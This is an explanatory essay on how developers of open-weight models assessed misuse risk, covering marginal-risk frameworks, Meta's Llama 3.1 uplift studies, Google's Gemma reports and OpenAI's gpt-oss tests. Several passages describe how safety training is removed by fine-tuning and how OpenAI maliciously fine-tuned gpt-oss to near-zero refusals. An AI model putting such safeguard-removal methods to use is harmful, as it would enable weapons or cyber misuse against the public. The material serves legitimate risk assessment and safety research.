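# How open-weight AI releases of 2024–2025 accounted for existing defenses against misuse

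## What a release assessment compares, and where defenses enter

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many developers keep their weights private and offer the model through a website or a programming interface (API), where they can monitor its use and cut off people who misuse it. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025.

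Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let a hospital or bank run it without sending data to anyone else. They also give the model to people who want to write malware or make a weapon. A developer considering a release therefore has to judge how much the model would add to what such people can already do, and what obstacles they would still face.

### What publication makes irreversible

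The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, described the consequences of publishing a model's weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report written under an executive order of President Biden. Anyone who has the weights can change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can also run the model on their own computers, which limits monitoring further. Removing the files from a download site does little to stop their spread, because people who already have them can pass them on. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

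After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still work with distribution channels to stop further downloads, and may be able to arrange some monitoring with commercial platforms that host the model, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). But it cannot revoke existing copies or, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, make sure that every copy receives a safety update. A company can release a closed model's weights at any later date, but cannot undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. A developer can partly repair a mistaken risk assessment of a closed model by restricting access, whereas the assessment of an open model has to hold for as long as copies circulate.

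### Marginal risk, absolute risk, baseline and uplift

Absolute risk is the total harm possible with a model, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what is possible with existing tools and models. If a model outputs facts about a virus that are also on Wikipedia, it adds little marginal risk, even though the facts may be dangerous.

Any statement about marginal risk must compare the release with a baseline, meaning a set of tools, models and defenses. The result depends on the baseline, since the same model might add a good deal of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with last month's open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, such as the same model offered only through an API, but they caution that anyone who uses that baseline must examine how well API safeguards work, since users can trick or fine-tune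 some closed models into harmful behavior too.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task when given the model. It differs from marginal risk, which concerns harm in the world. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) starts from this difference, arguing that a worrying result on a test of biological capability does not show how far the overall risk of a bioterrorist attack has risen. That risk also depends on whether anyone wants to attack and whether the attack would get past whatever might stop it.

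### Three kinds of protection

The first protections are built into the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some also remove hazardous material from the training data. Refusal training is the weaker of the two once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for others. Refusal tests, which measure how often a model declines harmful requests, are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made this objection to earlier releases in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, where they tested gpt-oss. Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, although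 a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

Deployer safeguards are filters and monitoring run by whoever operates the model. A company that builds a chatbot on open weights can screen prompts and responses, and can also close abusers' accounts. But an attacker who runs the model on a private machine is also the deployer, and has no reason to install a filter.

Societal defenses are protections that neither the developer nor the deployer runs, such as controls on materials, network security, policing and public health. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort them. They hold fixed which AI capabilities exist and how far these have spread, and then ask where along the path to harm society can still intervene. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write targeted phishing emails to a company's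 staff:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Companies could make staff names and contact details more difficult to collect, and a credible threat of punishment works at this point as well.
- Defence lowers the chance that the use succeeds. Staff training helps, as does limiting sensitive files to a few people.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company might keep misleading documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less to a buyer.

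None of these defenses depends on the model refusing requests, so all of them can keep working after the weights are published. But they may become less effective if the model helps attackers get around them, or increases the number of attacks beyond what the people running the defenses can handle.

### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework for marginal risk from threat modeling in computer security, where analysts trace an attack from the attacker's resources to the damage. The framework's six steps apply to one type of misuse at a time.

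1. Threat identification. Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Existing risk. Establish how much of this harm already occurs, or could occur, without open models.
3. Existing defenses. Describe how society, or particular institutions, already protect against it. Spam filters count, and so do laws.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Show what open models add, given the existing risk and the existing defenses.
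5. Ease of defending against new risks. Work out how defenses could change in response, including with the help of AI.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. Set out what the analysis takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve.

Assessing defenses separately from existing risk matters at the fourth step. Email filters may catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, in which case existing defenses already cover a new supply of such messages. Other defenses exist but have limited capacity. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which may overwhelm police resources.

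They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, against the steps: Hazell on spear-phishing, Seger and colleagues on malware, Musser on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues on pandemic pathogens, Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos on sexual images made without consent, and Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven incomplete.

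| Study | Existing defenses | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Absent | Brief mention, with little on how well email services and operating systems block such scams |
| Seger and colleagues | Partial | Examples such as rewards for reporting software bugs, without analysis of how much they help |
| Musser | Absent | Some reference to the efforts of platforms and developers, none to their effectiveness |
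| Gopal and colleagues | Partial | Scarce skills and existing immunity covered; controls on raw materials and DNA synthesizers missing |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Partial | Measures at two companies covered, with little on whether they work |
| Lakatos | Absent | No examination of technical or legal defenses |
| Thiel and colleagues | Complete | Law and platform moderation both covered |

Most of these studies mentioned defenses but did not estimate how well the defenses work. The same weakness affected the fourth step, where four of the seven studies gave no evidence of marginal risk.

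The scores need careful reading because Kapoor and colleagues did not require a study to have compared open models with anything before they included it, and they say that an incomplete score does not make a study's analysis wrong. Several of them also worked at organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. However, they gave a reason for each score and cited the relevant pages or sections, so readers can check their scoring. Researchers need to consider existing defenses to show that open models increase harm, as developers do to show that a release is safe.

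Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two cases, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low as of February 2024. Attackers had long had free tools for such searches, and defenders could use the same tools and models to find and repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved, so their judgment does not automatically apply to later, stronger models.

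For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, run it on a laptop or phone, and share it with others who had no technical skill. Social media platforms can remove known images, but people can easily share them on small or encrypted platforms instead.

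The framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of, so it is not a complete method for deciding on a release.

### How NTIA defined marginal risk

NTIA was answering a policy question, namely whether the US government should restrict the publication of weights. It defined marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights introduce beyond what comes from closed models or from other technologies. It then set three conditions, all of which an effect has to meet before it counts as marginal:

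- The effect differs in size between models with widely available weights and models without them.
- It is greater for large general-purpose models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

Together, these conditions set three baselines, which is a demanding test. The first excludes dangers that an open model shares equally with a closed one, and the third excludes those it shares with an earlier open model. NTIA considered the third most relevant to restrictions on publishing weights, because such restrictions cannot recall what people have already downloaded. It conceded that risks meeting all three conditions are hard to assess, partly because most research examines models after their release.

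NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe, a point developers can easily overlook when they borrow the concept of marginal risk. Small additions to risk can also accumulate over many releases. The concept was meant to keep the government from treating open models more strictly than comparable alternatives, not to certify a model as safe.

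None of the three conditions covers defenses, so a developer could follow the definition and compare its model with every relevant alternative without saying what would stop an attacker who had the model. NTIA raises defenses later, when it notes that the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also depends on laboratory equipment and expertise, access to materials and legal prohibitions.

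### A formula, with an invented example

Simple arithmetic shows how much can turn on that omission. Let N be the number of attempts at some harmful act over a period, p the chance that an attempt gains the capability it needs, and d the share of those capable attempts that defenses stop. A subscript 0 marks the value before release and 1 the value after. Then:

**added harm = N[p₁(1 − d₁) − p₀(1 − d₀)]**

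Each term in the bracket is the chance that an attempt gains the capability and then gets past the defenses. Multiplying their difference by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. The formula counts every success as equally harmful, so it would understate the effect of a model that made each attack more harmful. Protections inside the model and deployer safeguards mostly affect p, because they make the capability harder to obtain, while societal defenses mostly affect d.

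The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 100 attempts, and a release raises the chance of gaining the capability from 2% to 3%.

| Invented case | Expected successes before | Expected successes after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses stop 80% throughout | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No defenses | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Defenses fall from 80% to 70% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Defenses stay at 80%, attempts rise from 100 to 150 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

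In the first three rows, the capability test is perfect, so the developer knows that p rose from 2% to 3%. The added harm still varies fivefold. Saying that the release makes success "50% more likely" would be true in both of the first two rows but would not show the difference between them.

In the third row the model also helps attackers evade defenses. The formula splits into two parts that separate the effects:

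**added harm = N(p₁ − p₀)(1 − d₀) + Np₁(d₀ − d₁)**

The first part is the harm from extra capability with defenses unchanged, here 0.2. The second is the harm from weaker defenses, here 0.3. A test of capability alone would therefore miss more than half of the added harm. If defenses improved enough to stop about 87% of capable attempts, expected successes would return to 0.4 and the release would have added no harm. Tse and colleagues build the same dependence into their risk thresholds, so the same capability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time.

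In the last row, N is no longer assumed to stay fixed. There is particular reason to doubt that assumption for open weights, because publication gives the model to everyone at once, from people who can only run ready-made software to teams with large computing budgets. If a task becomes easier, more people may try it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) allows for this in a similar calculation, which subtracts the estimated risk without an AI assistant from the estimated risk with the assistant deployed. Its estimate of existing risk includes how much time novices would be willing to spend on causing harm. Newcomers might also be less skilled than the people already trying, which would lower the average p, and a surge in attempts might exhaust the defenders and lower d. Because the three quantities are not independent, an analyst who measures one while holding the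 other two fixed should state that assumption.

None of them is easy to measure. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported experts' view that variable biological data and the role of hands-on laboratory skill make uplift hard to quantify and credible baselines hard to set. The evidence for d, the share of attacks that defenses would stop, is even thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, which leaves developers little basis for an estimate.

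## Comparison with internet access: Meta's Llama 3.1 studies

Meta released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It ran two experiments with human participants for the release, one on hacking and one on planning chemical and biological attacks. In both, the baseline was people who could use the internet but no language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper for the release, describes the experiments. Meta concluded from the weapons experiment that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase "ecosystem risk" from chemical and biological attacks.

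Experiments like these measure uplift directly, unlike refusal tests and exam questions. How strongly they support a decision to publish a model depends on their design, the version of the model participants used, and how well test scores predict the outcome of a real attack.

### The hacking study

Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff. Half were experts in offensive security, the work of breaking into systems to find their weaknesses, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer attempted two challenges of similar difficulty on Hack The Box, a service that hosts simulated targets, with an hour for each. They had only the internet for the first challenge, and the internet plus Llama 3.1 405B, through a chat window, for the second.

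The researchers divided an attack into phases, from surveying the network to gaining higher privileges on the machine. They counted how many phases each volunteer completed and timed them. The Llama Team summarized the outcome as "insignificant uplift" for both groups and gave no figures. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a companion paper by Meta's security researchers (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for the changes below.

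| Group | Phases completed with the model | Time per phase with the model | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less | No |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less | No |

Some novices found the work less tiring with the model and felt they learned faster. Experts were less impressed, and one complained that the model often slowed things down by trying to be too helpful. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent", partly because the phases that went faster with the model would not have taken novices much longer without it.

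That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A gain of 22%, with nine minutes saved per phase in a one-hour session, is not obviously marginal. Results varied so much from person to person that the researchers could not distinguish the gain from chance, and they acknowledge in their summary of limitations that the study could detect only large effects. Many readers will take "insignificant uplift" to mean that the uplift was small, but the statistical finding was only that chance could have produced it.

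A rise in the average number of phases completed can also mean a proportionally larger rise in completed attacks. In a hypothetical four-phase attack, an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each phase, and the first failure ends the attempt. The attacker completes 0.94 phases on average and the whole attack about 6% of the time. If the chance per phase rises to 56%, the average rises by 22%, to 1.15 phases, while the share of attempts that succeed rises by more than half, to about 10%.

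Meta's study could not have detected such a change among novices, because the targets were too hard, or the one-hour limit too short, for any of them to complete every phase of either challenge. With zero successes among 31 novices, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The fixed order of conditions

All 62 volunteers worked for an hour without the model and then an hour with it, so the difference between the two hours includes the effects of anything else that changed. Wan and colleagues noted that volunteers could reuse methods they had learned in the first hour, and that some were under more time pressure in the second because the session ran into their scheduled meetings. They also noted that some volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output, and that the two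 targets may have differed in difficulty.

Practice would make the model look more useful than it was, and time pressure would make it look less useful. The published figures don't show which effect was stronger, so the study may have overstated or understated the uplift.

A common way to cancel the order effect is to have half the participants use the model first. Let m be the model's effect and o the effect of doing a challenge second. Participants who use the model second show a difference of m + o between their two sessions, while those who use it first show m − o. The average of the two is m. Meta observed only m + o because its participants all used the model second. However, people who start with the model may apply what they learned from it in the session without it. Two separate groups would avoid that problem, but would require more participants for the same precision.

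### The chemical and biological planning study

Meta used separate groups for the second experiment. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Meta recruited people according to their scientific or operational experience and paired them by skill. Low-skill pairs had no formal training, and moderate-skill pairs had some training and practical experience. The control teams had the internet, and the other teams also had Llama 3.1 (70B or 405B) with tools for searching the web, running code and retrieving passages from hundreds of preloaded scientific papers.

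Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then rated each stage of the plans on measures that included scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. To reduce individual bias, they followed a Delphi process, in which experts compare and revise their judgments over several rounds. Meta combined the ratings into one overall score.

The teams with Llama 3.1 did not score significantly higher than the control teams. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this held for all teams together, for each model size, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately.

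The design has three strengths. With a control group, Meta could attribute any difference in results to the model. The retrieval tools gave teams more help than an ordinary chatbot would have. Meta also included people with some relevant skill, who may be better able than beginners to use a model's advice.

### From the test result to "low risk"

Meta went from the scores to its conclusion in one sentence. It wrote that it had validated the results with specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and that it then judged the risk to be low. It did not define "ecosystem risk", which presumably means the danger from all the tools and information available to attackers, including Llama 3.1. Written out in full, the argument needs these steps:

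1. Plans made with the model did not score significantly higher than plans made without it.
2. The model therefore gave the teams little or no help.
3. It would give no more help to attackers who had modified it or had longer to work with it.
4. A model that adds little to a written plan adds little to a person's chance of carrying out an attack.
5. If it adds little to each person's chances, publishing it adds little to the total harm.

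Meta reported evidence for the first claim and relied on expert judgment for the other steps. The experts may have had good reasons for each of those steps, but Meta did not publish their reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether the experts considered modified models or existing defenses.

### Missing sample sizes and intervals

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. If a study finds no significant difference, the model may have had little effect, or the study may have been too small to detect the effect. Readers need the sample size and a confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data) to choose between these explanations.

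Meta published neither for the weapons study. It said that a preliminary study had included a "robust power analysis", but statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, so the claim means little without that size. With 10 teams in each group, for example, a standard comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely teams' scores vary). With 100 teams in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and Meta's result could fit either case.

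The subgroup results add less reassurance than they seem to, because splitting the teams by model size or weapon type leaves fewer teams in each comparison, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, reviewed nine published results of this kind. They express uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. For Meta's weapons study, they had to enter the sample size as "Not provided" and the ratio as "No data". They also entered no ratio for the hacking study, but they cite only the Llama Team's paper for it, and the figures in the companion paper imply ratios of 1.22 for novices and 0.94 for experts, measured by phases completed.

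Their review also shows how much a verdict of "not significant" can conceal:

| Study in the review | Participants | Uplift ratio | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning an attack | 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, research tasks | 100 people | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Not provided | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans, Claude Opus 4 | Not provided | 2.5 | Yes |
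| Meta, planning an attack | Not provided | Not published | No |

These studies set different tasks and scored them differently, so their ratios can't be used to rank the models. People using Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's study scored 70% higher than people without it (a ratio of 1.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. Without Meta's figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether its result resembled RAND's 0.94 or Anthropic's 1.7.

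Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test in such cases. The developer states in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. A small study tends to find "no significant uplift" under the usual method, which sounds reassuring, but in an equivalence test it tends to fail to show that the model is safe. The limit is still a matter of judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth detecting, and a developer who adopted that limit could accept a model that doubled or tripled people's performance.

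No realistic experiment could directly detect small changes in the chance of a rare success. For the earlier hypothetical release, which raised the chance of gaining a capability from 2% to 3%, the standard formula gives a sample of about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Scoring plans on a scale is a sensible alternative because even teams whose plans would fail contribute information, but it assumes that higher-scoring plans are more dangerous.

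### Which version of the model participants used

Users can remove safety training from published weights, so a test meant to support publication should use a model that does not refuse requests. If Llama 3.1 refused some of the teams' requests, those teams would have relied on the internet instead, and the study would have measured less uplift than an attacker could get from a modified copy.

The Llama Team did not report whether the model in the weapons study had undergone safety training, and Wan and colleagues did not specify which version they used in the hacking study. Wan and colleagues presented the hacking results as risk "without guardrail mitigations", but by guardrails they meant separate filters such as Llama Guard 3, which Meta released for companies that host the model. A model tested without these filters could still have been trained to refuse harmful requests.

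In an automated phishing test, Wan and colleagues at Meta had a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3.1, one without safety tuning, try to manipulate a simulated victim. They explained that they did not want safety tuning to obscure what the model could do. The same reasoning applies to both human studies.

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that wanted licensing for the most powerful models, published *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). The group criticized Meta for running "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". As far as it could tell from the technical report, Meta had tested only the safety-tuned version for catastrophic risks. It noted that researchers had removed the safety training of Llama 2, the previous generation, for $200, and it saw no evidence that Meta had tested how much Llama 3.1 could help with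 biological weapons once its safety training was removed.

The phishing test shows that the criticism does not apply to all of Meta's security work, but it does apply to the published evidence from the weapons study. Because Meta did not say which version of the model it used, the Center for AI Policy inferred that it was the tuned one. Meta may have used another, and could have settled the question with a single sentence naming the version. The study's value as evidence for an open release depends heavily on which version Meta used.

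Besides removing refusals, attackers can train the model further on specialized material or connect it to better tools. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to vary such conditions, along with the participants' training and their time with the model. They also recommend a third set of results from the model working alone, to show whether people are failing to use what it can do. Meta's retrieval and code tools covered some of these conditions, but Meta described no separate experiment with further training on hazardous material.

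### What an internet-only baseline leaves out

Meta's baseline was demanding in one respect. By July 2024 an attacker could already use other language models, some of them open, but Meta compared Llama 3.1 with internet access alone. This comparison attributes to Llama 3.1 any help that those models could also provide. If Llama 3.1 truly adds nothing to internet access, it should add little for someone who also has another model.

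Meta did not always use internet access as the baseline. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 could help run moderately convincing phishing campaigns on a large scale. But they judged it unlikely to pose a greater risk than other available models, because GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2 performed as well or better. This comparison supported the release, though a comparison with internet access alone might have shown uplift.

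Both baselines account for the resources attackers already have but omit the defenses they face. Even if Meta's result showed that the model adds no capability, as its conclusion requires, the release would still add harm under the earlier formula if it helped attackers get past defenses. A comparison of overall plan quality does not rule that out.

The weapons study came close to testing this. Its scenarios required teams to deal with restricted materials and avoid discovery, and the specialists rated how well each plan would evade detection. But Meta combined those ratings with the others and did not publish them. If the model had made plans stealthier but less accurate, the two changes could have canceled out in the overall score. The teams also never dealt with a real supplier or investigator, so the only defenses in the experiment were those the specialists had in mind when scoring.

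Neither human study could measure whether a model increases the number of attempted attacks, because Meta decided how many people took part. A model might increase that number by attracting newcomers or by letting one person run many attacks at once. Meta examined the second possibility for hacking by having Llama 3.1 70B and 405B attack a vulnerable machine without human help. The models could survey the network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. This is reasonable evidence that the models could not run such attacks alone in mid-2024 with a simple setup. Wan and colleagues added that skilled users might get better results by fine-tuning the model or building more elaborate software around it.

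The studies also fixed participants' time at one or six hours, whereas a person who downloads the weights can keep them for years. Sessions this short may miss the benefit of repeated advice after failures. They may also exaggerate the benefit of a model that saves time on a first draft, since people with only the internet might catch up in a week.

### RAND's objection to the developers' reasoning

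Brent and McKelvey (2025) rejected the argument, made in some safety assessments, that models' ability to explain dangerous biology matters little because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the US research institute RAND, they warned that assessments relying on this argument and on inadequate benchmarks could create a false sense of security.

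They based part of their case on a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal scientific training, and on past efforts to write down laboratory procedures in full. From these examples they drew up a list of "elements of success" in technical projects that a model can describe in words. They then held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about reconstructing a live virus, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. The University of Virginia blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes their argument that what looks like one barrier of unspoken skill is a set of separate abilities, many of which a model can explain.

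This contradicts Meta's conclusion more than its data. A dialogue can show that a model gives correct instructions, but not how much further a person would get with the model than with search engines and published papers. Llama 3.1 could have given accurate guidance in RAND's dialogues and still provided no measurable advantage in Meta's experiment, if the control teams found equally good guidance online. The Norwegian case is also only indirect evidence of what a model would add. According to the blog post, the man relied heavily on online sources, so his success is evidence that determined amateurs are dangerous without a model.

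In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey also objected that benchmarks overlook help to people who already have skills. This objection applies less to Meta than to a developer who relied on exam questions, because Meta tested moderately skilled planners as well as expert hackers. Their argument about tacit knowledge has more force, because it challenges an assumption a developer might make, that even a good plan would fail in the laboratory. Meta did not state that assumption in its paper, though the specialists who endorsed its conclusion may have made it.

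*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a view similar to Meta's from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which held that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully increase bioweapon risks beyond existing sources of information.

### A randomized trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can do the physical work, which scored plans and dialogues do not show. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers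 (filters that block hazardous requests) turned off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

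The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Readers can see from these published numbers that the trial is evidence against a very large effect on completion but cannot exclude a moderate one. Meta's statement of "no significant uplift" does not let readers make that distinction.

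The secondary results lean toward a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

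The trial only partly supports either side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Most novices failed the full sequence even with access to leading models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching a technique conveys something that written advice does not. But more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill.

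The trial provides indirect but useful evidence about Llama 3.1. Its participants used newer and generally stronger models than Meta's, for far longer than six hours. If those models gave novices at most a modest advantage in laboratory work, Llama 3.1 probably did not give them a large one. The trial therefore supports Meta's low estimate for novices better than Meta's own published evidence does.

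The inference does not extend to people with training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory that already stocked the materials they chose from, so the trial did not measure whether a model helps someone obtain them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because biology-specific models have improved since the trial and novices may learn to use such systems better.

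## Comparison with other available models: OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

Meta's human studies compared people who had Llama 3.1 with people who had only the internet. By 2025 that baseline was out of date, because several companies had published the weights of capable models and attackers could use those too. A developer could therefore argue that a new open model adds little risk, since an attacker without it would download another.

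The argument is useful to a developer who knows little about society's defenses. In the earlier formula, a release adds no harm if attackers are as likely to gain a capability with existing models as with the new one, and if the number of attempts and the strength of the defenses stay the same. This holds whether defenses stop 10% or 90% of capable attempts. But if the new model makes attackers even somewhat more likely to gain the capability, the added harm depends on what share of capable attempts the defenses stop.

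Google made this argument in one sentence when it released its first Gemma models in February 2024. OpenAI tested it before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and found that an existing open model performed close to gpt-oss on most but not all of its biology tests.

### Google's Gemma reports

Gemma is Google's family of relatively small open-weight models. In *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on the first generation, Google DeepMind cited "the capabilities of larger systems accessible within the existing ecosystem" and concluded that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". It did not say which systems it meant or how Gemma compared with them on dangerous tasks.

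Google DeepMind acknowledged that it could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma, that the release was irreversible, and that no established framework existed for evaluating harm from open models. Given these limits, its argument rests mostly on the comparison with larger systems. That comparison is loose because "accessible" systems could include closed models behind an API, and a weaker open model may still help someone whom a closed model's safeguards would stop.

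In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google tightened the wording, comparing the release with "larger and more powerful open models". This is a better baseline, because attackers can strip the safeguards from those models too. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has nearly the same sentence but shortens the phrase to "larger powerful open models".

By then size was a poor guide to capability. Google reported scores from Chatbot Arena, where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 1338, while Llama 3.1 405B, a model 15 times as large, scored 1269. Of the open models Google listed, only DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 1363, which means people would prefer its answers to Gemma 3's about 54% of the time. These scores do not measure hazardous knowledge. Gemma 3 may well have contained less information about weapons than the larger models did, but Google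 published no comparison that would show this.

Google tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards, and described the model's knowledge as "low" without giving scores. It did not report trying to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning. Google said it had tested earlier Gemma models for extreme risks but chose a "streamlined" set of tests for this one, reasoning that thorough tests of a stronger model often give enough assurance about weaker ones. That reasoning holds if the stronger model proved harmless with its safeguards off, but Google did not name the stronger model. The Gemma 3 report includes a weapons-knowledge test that the first Gemma report lacks, but its claim about added risk is still a one-sentence judgment.

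### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI released two models in August 2025 and focused its risk tests on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. This model has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion for each word fragment it processes, and it fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the released version stayed below the company's indicators of High capability in all three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI then investigated two further questions.

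1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing gpt-oss-120b significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. It needed both answers because a model below High could still be the most dangerous one anyone can download, and matching its rivals would not make a model safe if they were all dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in his newsletter essay *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right rule for a company set on publishing weights, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing".

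Whether a model reaches High capability is mainly a question of absolute risk, though it includes a comparison, because in biology OpenAI counts a model as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats beyond what they could get without it. Whether a model advances the capabilities of open models is a question of marginal risk. OpenAI asked this second question only for biology, the area where gpt-oss was most capable, and considered even its own best released models well below High in cybersecurity.

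### Malicious fine-tuning

To estimate how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained it further, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general scientific ability intact. They then tried to raise its skill by training one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. They kept the resulting models private.

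OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few criminals could match, so the test probably overstates what a typical attacker would achieve. Testing for a strong attacker is appropriate for open weights because a single skilled team can modify a model and republish it for everyone else.

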